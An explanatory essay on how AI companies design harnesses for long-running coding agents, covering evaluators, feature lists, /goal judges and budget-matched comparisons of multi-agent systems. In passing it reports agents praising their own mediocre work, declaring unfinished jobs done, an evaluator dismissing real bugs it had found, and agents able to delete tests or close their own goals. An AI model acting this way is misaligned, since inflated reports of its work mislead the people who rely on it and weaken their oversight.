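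Cognition adds that a model has no ego, so it can judge its own work more fairly than a person could. But Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too generous at first, but engineers found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the coder critical of itself. Cognition's figures don't separate the benefit of a fresh context from the benefit of a second look at the code.

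The coder's full history becomes useful again after the review. Devin knows from it what the user asked for, so Devin decides which of the reported bugs to act on, and the reviewer can influence the code only through Devin. Without this step, the two agents could get stuck in a loop, override the user's wishes or start on work that nobody wanted.

### The smart friend

Yan's article also describes a way to save money, which Cognition calls the "smart friend". A small, fast model does the work and calls a larger, more expensive one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this in October 2025 with its own SWE-1.5, which produces 950 tokens a second, as the small model and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the larger one. The setup was cheap and fast, but SWE-1.5 was bad at choosing when to call Sonnet 4.5 and what to ask it about. ZenML describes the difficulty as how a "dumber model" can "know it's at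 its limits".

Cognition found some partial remedies. Engineers can have the small model ask for help at least once on every task, or whenever it runs into a merge conflict. It also helps to send the friend the full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?", because a narrow question may leave out the real problem. The friend also needs some training, because if the small model never opened an important file, the friend tends by default to guess at its contents instead of telling the small model to read it and come back.

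These measures didn't make up for a weak model in charge. The newer SWE-1.6 did better, though still not as well as Cognition wanted, and the company now thinks it has to train its models for this kind of exchange. The arrangement worked best when both models were among the strongest available. Claude and GPT, for example, could each consult the other on tasks the other did better, such as debugging or writing tests. But paying for two expensive models eliminates most of the savings.

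Cursor cut costs with the opposite arrangement, in which a strong planner model gives explicit instructions to cheap worker models. The planner decides which work is easy enough to delegate, so the weaker models don't have to detect when a problem is too hard for them. Both companies' results suggest that the model in charge of the whole task has to be strong, whether or not it has helpers.

Cognition is less enthusiastic about agents that negotiate freely. It gave Devins a tool for messaging one another, and Yan describes the result as chaotic. The company mostly has one Devin divide large projects among other Devins, each on its own machine. Several agents then write at once, so the single-writer rule holds only within each agent's share of the work.

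### Anthropic takes its harness apart

Anthropic tried to get Claude to build complete applications without human help, starting with a system that had a lot of structure and then removing pieces of it. Rajasekaran (2026) describes the experiments in *Harness design for long-running application development*.

The first component removed was the context reset. Anthropic had added resets because of a habit in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it calls "context anxiety". As the model approached what it took to be the end of its context window, it hurried to finish and cut the work short. Compaction didn't stop this, but resets did, though they used extra tokens and time. Fortune (2025) reports that Cognition noticed a related habit, in which Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes and summaries for itself, more noticeably near the end of the window.

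Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session for the whole build, compacting the context whenever it grew too long. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that with the new model the resets had become "just overhead".

The new harness still had three agents:

- The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It stayed away from technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
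- The generator wrote all the code. It worked in sprints, short stages that each added one feature.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator had to fix the problems.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One sprint had 27 criteria for a single editing screen. Only one agent wrote code, as in Cognition's revised design.

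Rajasekaran gave the harness and an agent working alone the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The solo agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, according to notes on the experiment by a blogger also called Yan. The harness took six hours and cost $200. The solo agent's program looked fine at first, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the player's input. The harness planned 16 features in ten sprints and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play until a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

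The evaluator had a large part in this. In *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, Fode lists two of the bugs it found. A tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. Users also couldn't reorder animation frames, because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. A solo agent could easily miss such bugs if it only reread its own code. Still, the harness cost about 22 times as much as the solo agent on one run of one request, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the extra work.

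Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting most of it at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which was a further reason to simplify. With the new model, the sprints were unnecessary, and the evaluator could wait until the generator had finished a complete version.

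The test was to build a program for composing and mixing music in a web browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The run cost less than the game maker, but both the model and the application had changed, so the difference doesn't measure the cost of the sprints.

### What better models still needed

Rajasekaran concludes from this that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about something the model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) and *Scaling Managed Agents* make the same point. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells both the models and a hosted harness that it keeps up to date for customers.

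Other companies' experience fits the lesson, though. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file, because large models were bad at formatting edits precisely. The small model often misunderstood slightly ambiguous instructions. By mid-2025, one model more often did both jobs, according to Yan's essay. Yan also recalls in the Latent Space interview that when Claude Sonnet 3.7 arrived, much of the work on Devin was removing parts it no longer needed.

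Rajasekaran kept the planner and the evaluator even with Opus 4.6, so a capable model and a long session were not yet enough on their own. Without the planner, the generator started building immediately and produced an application that looked finished but had fewer features. The evaluator found faults in a music program that also looked finished: users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

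Anthropic was able to remove the resets and sprints that divided the work over time, but it kept separate agents for planning, building and checking. This is weak evidence that planning needs its own agent, since Devin writes its own plan before it starts and Rajasekaran doesn't report testing a generator that did the same. The evidence for a separate evaluator is stronger, because agents judged their own work very leniently.

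The evaluator needed a lot of human tuning. In early runs it would find a real problem, convince itself that the problem didn't matter, and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, but it still missed bugs in features that were hard to reach. Opus 4.6 could reliably do many things on its own that Opus 4.5 couldn't, and for those the evaluator only added expense. It still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability. A better model can do more on its own, but buyers may then ask for harder things, and Rajasekaran expects useful harness designs to change with the models instead of disappearing.

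More time also didn't guarantee a better result. In a separate experiment on web page design, the generator spent up to four hours on each page, revising it 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's criticism. The later versions were generally better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

### From two hours to a night

Two hours of coherent work is short compared with the projects companies want done. Cognition has tried much longer runs. Yan says in the Latent Space interview that one Devin, left running without a swarm and managing its own context, rebuilt a system like Windows. Cognition didn't publish that demonstration, so outsiders can't examine the code as they could with Cursor's browser.

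In another experiment, Cognition tried to build real products with AI agents, merging every change automatically and reviewing none of the code. With the best models of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. By then, changing the colour of a button could mean finding ten versions of it in the code and later discovering that one had been missed. Cursor's old fleet, whose planners ran in parallel, had similarly duplicated work. Yan doesn't say whether Cognition's agents worked in parallel, but an agent working alone can cause the same problem if it writes a new button without looking for the old one. Using a single writer prevents conflicts with work in progress, but preventing conflicts with existing code still requires review or careful reading.

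Newer models can work alone for longer. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says that agents used to stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour" before they drifted. When he told Claude Fable 5 to keep working overnight, he found in the morning that it had made real progress for eight hours straight. Rajasekaran reports two hours for Opus 4.6, which is longer than the earlier limit Alberti describes, probably because the tasks and the standards for what counts as drift were different.

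Alberti's account is a customer story on Anthropic's website, and it describes the best nights rather than the average one. In its most useful example, an earlier Opus model had finished a database migration but introduced a series of subtle bugs, while Fable 5 first stated the conditions that had to remain true throughout and then kept to them. The billing migration needs this too, since no customer's invoice may change, but it lasts 336 hours, 42 times as long as Alberti's night. Fable 5 also still failed most of the hardest problems in Frontier Code, Cognition's test of whether code is good enough for a real codebase, scoring about 30% compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model.

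## The view that files and planners hold the goal

A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) finds that agents with the newest models keep going far longer than seemed likely a year earlier, but a whole project still doesn't fit in one session. Whatever resumes a two-week project in the morning has to find out what the project is for. On the third view, the dispute over one agent or many is therefore partly about labels. A product sold as a long-running agent is usually a series of short runs that read and write the same files, and a fleet is a set of short runs that do so at the same time. In both cases the goal is in the files and in whichever planner reads them, so the number of agents matters less than where the goal is and who can change it.

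*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes the Ralph loop, which Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularised, as a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, starts a fresh agent on it with any saved notes, runs the tests, records what happened and repeats. Each agent lasts for only one task, and the script can't understand any of the tasks. Osmani explains that the loop can still work on one project for days because the filesystem keeps the notes and results after each agent ends.

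### The initializer and its feature list

Anthropic published a more careful version of this view in November 2025. Its engineers had given Opus 4.5 short requests, such as building a copy of the company's chat website claude.ai, and let it work through one context window after another. Anthropic describes two ways this failed. The agent often tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation and spent much of its time guessing what had happened. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summary didn't always give clear instructions. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot was already working and declare the job done.

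Anthropic's remedy was to have the agent write down the whole job before building any of it. The first session gets its own prompt, which makes it an "initializer". It turns the user's request into a list of features, writes a script that launches the application, starts a progress file for later sessions to add to, and saves a first version of the code in Git, which records changes. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for checking it, and a pass mark that is initially "false", so an agent is less likely to declare the job done while many entries are still marked as failing. To check the "New Chat" button, for example, a session has to click it, confirm that a new conversation opens, and look for that conversation in the sidebar.

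Every later session works on one feature. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), each session first checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the record of changes, and picks the most important unfinished feature. Then it starts the application and tests the basics before adding anything. In the claude.ai copy, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and waiting for a reply. Without this test, a session might build a new feature on top of something the previous session had broken. At the end, the session saves its changes, updates the progress file and leaves the code ready for another developer to build on.

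The list depends on the models that edit it. Anthropic stored it as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to change or delete entries there than in ordinary text. AI Engineer (2026), which covers a conference talk on the harness, gives the same reason. Anthropic also told each session in the prompt that it was "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", but nothing in the design prevented an agent from doing so.

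The coding agent also decided for itself when a feature passed, often too early. It would change the code, run a few narrow tests and miss that the feature didn't work for someone using the website. ZenML reports that results improved a great deal once Claude could click through the application in a browser like a user. But the browser tool couldn't show Claude pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them stayed buggier. Anthropic gave no completion rates, bug counts or costs, and it had tuned the harness for web applications. The claim that the files prevent the two failures therefore depends on the engineers' own account, although it is easy to see why a list of unfinished features would help.

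### Agents that mostly sleep

The initializer harness goes straight from one session to the next until the list is finished. Much office work has long gaps, for example while a test runs overnight or a manager decides whether to approve a change. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) explains how to build agents for such work. The agent seems to the user to be running all the time, but it is asleep for most of that time and uses no tokens while asleep. When an event wakes it, it does one task, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. Each run has its own session, and the saved state carries over to the next run.

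The guide names five parts that software has to supply around the model, starting with an event inbox. An event might be a message from the user, a scheduled task or a notice from another program. If every source called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. So each source adds its event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background program takes events from it and starts the runs. The list also records each event's status, so the system can recognise duplicates.

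The other four parts are timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Timers wake the agent at a set time even if nobody has contacted it. Memory carries information from one run to the next. Permissions limit what the agent may do, which matters more when nobody is watching. The outbox sends the agent's results to the user.

Cursor offers something similar. A user can ask its agent in Slack, a workplace chat program, to check back in an hour. An agent that has opened a pull request automatically monitors it and resumes work to fix failed tests or respond to comments from other programs. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, records that an agent can wait for up to 180 days and then resume in the same conversation. Cursor's agent therefore resumes with its old transcript or a summary of it, while Anthropic's design relies on what each run saved.

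An agent can be called "long-running" even if it works only in short bursts. In the hypothetical billing migration, suppose an always-on agent wakes for five minutes every hour to look for wrong invoices. Over the project's 336 hours, it runs 336 times and works for a total of 28 hours. The company could fairly say that one agent watched its billing system for two weeks.

According to Anthropic, always-on agents have become more practical because models are better at judging what the user wants and when to check in, and because they are cheaper, especially for long tasks. Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, but by only 40% on typical work. Anthropic sells these models, but its first reason is still a concession to the other side of the argument, because if files were enough, always-on agents would not have had to wait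 for models with better judgment.

Unlike a feature list, an always-on agent's goal may have no end point, as with an instruction to keep the invoices correct. Each run finishes, but the cycle repeats until a person stops it. The goal is in a file, as in the third view, but the agent writes part of that file by adding to its own memory. Its idea of the job can therefore shift over the months without anyone deciding to change it. Osmani warns of "memory drift", in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and starts to use it everywhere.

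### Who decides when a goal is met

The `/goal` command is for jobs that are longer than one request but still have an end. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists it among Claude Code's new features, and Cursor added a version on 19 August. Normally, a coding agent works for one turn and returns control to the user. With `/goal`, the user types a condition, and the software starts another turn whenever one ends without meeting it.

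In Claude Code, the goal is a text of up to 4,000 characters that belongs to one session. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* gives the example that all tests in a certain folder pass and an automatic check of code style finds no problems. It advises users to add how Claude should prove that it has finished and what it must not change along the way. The goal also serves as Claude's first instruction.

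After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, cheap model, which is Haiku by default. This judge has three possible verdicts:

- *Not yet met.* Claude starts another turn, with the judge's reason as guidance.
- *Met.* Claude Code removes the goal and records the success.
- *Impossible.* Claude Code removes the goal and records the failure, along with the reason.

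This stops Claude from ending the project just by announcing that it is finished, which was one of the two failures that the initializer harness addressed. But the judge can't run commands or open files, so it reads only what Claude has put into the conversation. If Claude ran the tests before its last change to the code, the judge could detect that only from the order of events in the transcript. Anthropic's later application builder had a more demanding evaluator, which used the finished program, and even that evaluator missed bugs.

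The user can replace or clear the goal at any time. Claude Code also clears it after an error that only the user can fix, such as an empty credit balance. It stops the loop if Claude spends several turns answering the judge without using any tools. If the user reopens a closed session, an active goal comes back, but the turn count, clock and spending total restart from zero. A user who wants a limit can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Anthropic explains that Claude then reports its progress against the limit and the judge decides from the conversation whether Claude has reached it, so the limit depends on models interpreting the condition correctly.

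Cursor attaches the goal to a conversation and keeps starting turns as long as the session is open. In *Goal command on cli*, chrwc, a user of its command-line program, complained that a goal had been running for a day and that the screen didn't show what it was doing. The agent finally stopped when chrwc swore at it. According to a reply in the same thread, pressing Ctrl+C only pauses a goal, which becomes active again if the user reopens the conversation and sends a message. To end the goal for good, the user has to tell the agent to mark it as complete, which means the agent doing the work can close its own goal.

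Similarly, OpenAI's *Follow a goal* explains that the coding agent Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition, though users can pause, resume or clear the goal with commands. Agents tend to judge their own work leniently, so Cursor and OpenAI rely more on the honesty and care of the working model than Anthropic does. None of the three companies has published figures on how often its agents stop too early or too late.

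A judge is also only as useful as the condition it is given. OpenAI recommends goals that are larger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended list of chores, and advises users to define "done" before the agent starts. For a migration, "done" might mean that the new system passes its tests and the company can still switch back to the old one. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent has its own `/goal` command, gives similar advice about vague goals and lets users attach a fuller "completion contract" to them. This limits the third view, because the goals that people can keep in a short text and check by machine are mostly ones like passing tests, emptying a queue or getting a file under a certain size.

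### A planner that keeps the goal

Cognition gives the goal to a planner. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a main Devin that divides up a large job, assigns the pieces to other Devins, follows their progress, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Each of the other Devins has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a browser and command line, and starts with an empty context so that it can concentrate on its piece.

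One use Cognition suggests is replacing an application's icon set. The manager agent writes a reusable instruction for each independent part, and the child agents work in parallel and run tests before reporting back. Each child needs little information about the project, while the manager has to keep track of which parts exist, which are finished, and whether the results fit together.

The manager has more control over its children than Cursor's planners have over their workers. It can send a child corrections in the middle of a task, put it to sleep or shut it down. It can also read the full record of what a child did, see where the child got stuck, and divide the next task differently. It can schedule reminders to itself so that it doesn't forget about a child. The user can also change a child's instructions by writing to it directly, and the manager may have to read the child's record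 to find out.

Managed Devins are the hardest case for the idea that files hold the goal. The children's assignments are short texts, but the overall plan seems to be mostly in the manager's session, and Cognition doesn't mention a separate file that a new manager could take over. If so, the project does have one long-running agent, the manager.

| | Location of the goal | Who may change it | Who decides that the work is done | What survives a restart |
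|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initializer harness | Feature list in the project's files | The initializer writes it; later sessions update the pass marks | The coding agent, after testing | Feature list, progress file, start-up script, code and its history |
| Always-on agent | Saved state and the events in the inbox | The user, through new events; the agent, which saves to the state after each run | The agent, for each task; the job as a whole has no end | Saved state and the list of events |
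| `/goal` in Claude Code | Condition attached to the session | The user | A separate small model that reads the conversation | The condition, but not the turn count, clock or spending total |
| `/goal` in Cursor | Objective attached to the conversation | The user; the agent can close it | The agent | The objective, paused until the user's next message |
| Managed Devins | The manager's session and the assignments it sends out | The user and the manager | The manager, after the children test their work | Cognition doesn't specify |

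Of these systems, only Claude Code leaves the decision to a model that takes no part in the work, as Cursor's early fleet did with its judge. Written goals also have a practical advantage, because a person can open a feature list, correct an entry and expect the next session to work from the new version. It is much harder to find out what an agent regards as its goal after two weeks in one transcript, and harder still to be sure that a correction has changed it. The advantage of written goals shrinks when the agent can edit them too, as it can at least partly in most of these designs.

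### One agent or several?

It was already hard to say how many agents a system had before any of these products existed. In November 2024, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg concluded in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* that the line between one agent and several is often arbitrary. His example is a program that teaches its user about a topic. One agent fetches documents, another removes the irrelevant ones and another writes a summary. A programmer could instead call them three tools that one agent uses, and the program would do exactly the same thing. Separate prompts, separate models and parallel work don't settle the question, because a single agent can have all of these.

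Goldberg proposes that a system really has several agents if at least some of them have a state that the others can't see, that persists from one call to the next, and that affects what they do. For example, a verifier that repeatedly checks a coder's work is an agent in its own right if it remembers its earlier objections and the previous version of the code. If it starts afresh each time, the coder is in effect calling a function.

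Anthropic's initializer harness counts as one agent under this test. Forty coding sessions have forty transcripts, but no transcript is reused after its session ends, and whatever a session passes on is in files that every other session can read. Most of Cursor's workers are function calls by the same reasoning, since each ends after one task. Child Devins are closer to being agents, because the manager can send them further messages and they remember the earlier ones. But the manager can also read everything they have done, so their state isn't private. By this standard, the billing fleet with its hundred workers may be no more "multi-agent" than the single agent it competes with.

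This supports the third view, but the same test also shows its limit. A long transcript is private state. If an agent has worked on the billing system for two weeks and learned things it never wrote down, a fresh agent with the same files is not an equal replacement. Goldberg notes a similar problem with delegation, where even better-qualified helpers may produce a worse result because they don't see the whole project. So the number of agents matters whenever the files leave out something the work needs.

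### What gets lost between sessions

Osmani lists gradual loss of the goal among the unsolved problems of long-running agents. An agent summarises the original goal, later summarises the summary, and after enough rounds the goal has lost some of its detail. A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the billing migration runs as a chain of 112 sessions of three hours, each session rewrites the handoff notes, and the rule that no invoice may change survives each rewriting with probability q. The probability that it is still in the notes at the end is

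P(rule survives) = q^112

If q is 98%, the rule has only a 10% chance of surviving all 112 sessions. If the rule is instead in a specification that no session may edit, it will still be there at the end. A session may still overlook it, and if each has a 2% chance of doing so, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. But a session that overlooks the specification makes one mistake, which a test or a later session can find, while a rule missing from the notes is missing for every later session. This is a good reason to follow Osmani's advice and write down what counts as finished, in a separate file, before the agent starts. The quality of the model still matters, because reading the specification properly 98% of the time is not good enough on a project of this length unless something catches the errors.

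Specifications mostly contain what people knew at the beginning. Much of an experienced engineer's value comes from what they learn later, such as which approach failed and why, or which test sometimes fails for no apparent reason. An agent learns such things as it works, but may not recognize that they are worth recording. Anthropic describes the basic difficulty with memory as having to decide what to remember before knowing what comes next.

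One solution is to keep a complete log of each session outside both the model's context window and the harness, as Anthropic does in Managed Agents, its hosted service. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. The model can also reread parts of the log, such as the events that led up to a mistake. This makes bad summaries less harmful, since the original events are still in the log.

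But an agent can have a complete log without knowing what is in it. Suppose one test in the billing project has failed three times because a server was slow, and the agent has learned to rerun it. The log records all three failures, but a fresh agent that sees a fourth has no particular reason to search for them and might spend an hour looking for a bug that doesn't exist. To prevent this, someone has to notice the pattern and write it down, or the agent has to be good at guessing when to search the log.

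Anthropic's later work moved partway back towards continuity by dropping context resets, which it had found work only if the handoff contains enough for the next agent to continue. Longer sessions reduced the need for handoffs, but the project's goal stayed in a document, and the planner, generator and evaluator still communicated through files that one agent wrote and another read and answered.

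Cursor's SQLite experiment gives a rough idea of how much depends on the system around the models. Better organisation narrowed the gap in test scores between the best and worst choice of models from 66 percentage points to 12. Cursor changed many things besides where the goal was kept, so this result only partly supports the third view. Cursor's continuous executor failed despite its notes and reminders, which is evidence against the view.

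More written structure isn't always better. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, reports that Asana, which makes project management software, had up to four agents rewrite the tests for its web interface. Asana first tried giving the agents more structure, but a five-sentence prompt worked better. The job may have needed little explanation because the old tests already showed what the new ones had to check. An engineer also checked the agents' progress twice a day and reviewed every change before it went in, so the old tests and the engineer each held part of the goal.

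## Do many agents beat one at the same computing cost?

The best-known result in favour of using many agents comes from Anthropic's research feature, which searches the web to answer complicated questions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent, running on Claude Opus 4, that plans the research and starts three to five subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context window, and send the lead agent summaries of their findings. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the search, but the single agent failed because it searched one step at a time.

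The 90.2% is a relative gain, so if a single agent scored 40%, the team would score 76%. The team also used far more computing. In the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic says that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. If more tokens usually bring better scores, a team with nearly four times as many as a single agent would probably win even if dividing the work added nothing. Token use isn't the only factor, though. The Decoder reports that moving to a better model helped more than doubling the token budget did, and Anthropic's team won even though most of its members ran on the weaker model.

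Researchers use a matched budget to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of extra computing. Both systems get the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens, time or money. Anthropic's comparison did not use one. It shows that a buyer willing to pay for 15 chats' worth of tokens can get better research, but not that a team of agents is the best way to use those tokens.

Anthropic has since become more cautious. *Building Effective AI Agents* repeats the 90.2% figure but limits it to complex tasks with several independent directions to pursue at once. In January 2026 the company published a guide to multi-agent systems whose main argument, according to gu-log (2026), is that most people don't need one. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports the guide's estimate that such systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single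 agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, send messages between agents and summarise results for handoffs. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. Its advice to use fewer tokens deserves some weight because Anthropic sells them.

### Voting and debating

The simplest way to use more computing without any coordination is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In a debate, several agents answer separately, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Many published tests compare a debate only with one answer from one model, so any improvement could come from the discussion or just from generating more answers.

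Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the gain in two. Let p(team) be the accuracy of the agents that communicate, p(single) the accuracy of one answer, and f the best accuracy that anyone could get from the same budget without communication between agents. Then

p(team) − p(single) = [p(team) − f] + [f − p(single)]

The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra computing. Nobody knows f exactly, so experimenters use the accuracy of a vote instead. If the vote uses no more computing than the debate, its accuracy can't be higher than f, so the coordination effect is at most the debate's lead over the vote.

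Choi and colleagues compared single answers, votes and debates across 14 combinations of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' first answers, given before any agent had read the others, was right 74.7% of the time. After the five agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time. Debate therefore beat a single answer by 4.5 percentage points, but only because the extra samples added nearly 8 points, of which the discussion lost about 3.

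The vote was also much cheaper. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds. In every round each agent reads the question and writes an answer, which costs as much as KT single samples. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1 agents. If r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the whole debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

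single samples. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20. A test that compares this debate with a vote among five samples therefore gives the debate four times the budget.

The computing needed for reading grows with the square of the number of agents. If a hundred agents read one another's work once, the same formula gives 5,150 samples, compared with 200 for both rounds without any reading. Cursor's workers avoid most of this reading because each reports only to the planner that requested its task.

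### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies, which together tested 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies reported results against both a single answer and a sampled baseline such as a vote, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in only 123 of them, and in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single answer were large enough to distinguish from statistical noise.

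The other 70 wins remained, but a win over a vote doesn't prove that coordination helped if the vote used fewer tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the stated resource as the multi-agent system, and rules one out only if the baseline used no more than that system. By this standard, the multi-agent system was ahead in 51 of the 516 configurations and not ahead in 356, and the other 109 couldn't be decided from the evidence.

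Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or matched baseline, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. In the 114 comparisons that matched some resource, which are the most relevant to performance at equal computing, they were only 1.2 points less accurate. That is roughly a tie, but buyers would presumably want a more complicated system to do better than tie.

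These averages don't represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and one study contributed 180 of the 516 configurations. The opposite bias also exists, because people who invent a multi-agent method choose the baselines. One method in the audit was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines its inventors chose, but 2.4 points behind when other researchers tested it later.

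### What agents can learn from each other

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents with the same evidence can't give each other any new information about the right answer. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that all the agents share, and X₁ to X_K whatever each agent has to itself. Write I(A; B | C) for how much B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Then

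if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; messages | S) = 0

An agent's message can contain only what the agent works out from its evidence, plus some randomness. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence could work out anything useful in the message without reading it.

Real models aren't perfect reasoners, and they often do better if they think for longer. Reading another agent's argument is one way to think for longer, so the proof doesn't imply that a debate must lose to a vote using the same amount of compute. It does remove the most natural reason to expect the debate to win, which is that several agents have more information than one, because five copies of the same model with the same prompt have no more information than one copy.

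Agents with different evidence can in principle learn a lot from each other, even when no single piece of evidence is useful on its own. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the sum is odd. An agent that knows only two of the numbers can still only guess, but it can work out the answer once it knows the third. Anthropic's research system resembles this case more than a debate does, because each subagent reads different web pages.

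Having different evidence isn't enough if the agents don't share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with llama3.1:8b, a small open model, on questions about choosing between four candidates. Each of five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After a debate, the agents chose correctly only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the debates. A vote without discussion, using about the same number of tokens, was right 1% of the time. One agent that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

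A stronger model would probably share more, and Cognition's experience with agents that disagree suggests that models have improved at this. The gap between 18% and 92.5% still illustrates why Yan wanted one agent to have the full context. If all the evidence fits in one window, splitting it among agents creates a communication problem.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where every agent had the same evidence, the debate scored 56.7% and a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, a difference within the margin of error. The debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated. Someone who trusts agreement between agents would therefore be misled much more often by the debate.

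A simple model helps explain when discussion hurts. In each round, suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The group's accuracy then moves towards

p* = a / (a + b)

If discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the break-even accuracy p* is 75%. Discussion therefore improves agents that start at 60% accuracy but makes those that start at 85% worse. The better the model already is at a task, the more likely discussion is to do harm. A reliable outside check rejects most changes from right to wrong. This lowers b, the share of right agents misled, and as b falls towards zero, p* rises towards 100%. A good set of tests can provide this check for software, which is one reason to be careful about applying results on exam questions to fleets of agents that write code.

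### Equal thinking on multi-step questions

Tran and Kiela (2026) ran a more direct test in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They matched single-agent and multi-agent systems on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Their questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue sets, take several steps to answer. To find the birthplace of a museum's architect, for example, a model first has to work out who the architect was.

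They start from a theoretical argument much like the one about shared evidence. If one agent has the full context C and passes on a message M that it made from C, then M can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A single agent that uses its context perfectly should therefore do at least as well as a team that works from messages. Models use their context imperfectly, so Tran and Kiela also predicted that teams would catch up once a single agent had enough trouble finding the relevant information in its context.

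They compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

- *Sequential:* a planner splits the question into steps, and workers solve them in order.
- *Subtasks:* workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- *Roles:* two agents answer the question, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- *Debate:* two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- *Ensemble:* several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

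The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
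| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, but three of the five teams had almost caught up by 10,000. Most of the teams easily beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set that result aside because none of the systems can reason usefully in so few tokens. The single agent's accuracy hardly rose after 1,000 tokens, so on these questions neither arrangement would have done much better with a larger budget than a single agent did with 1,000 tokens.

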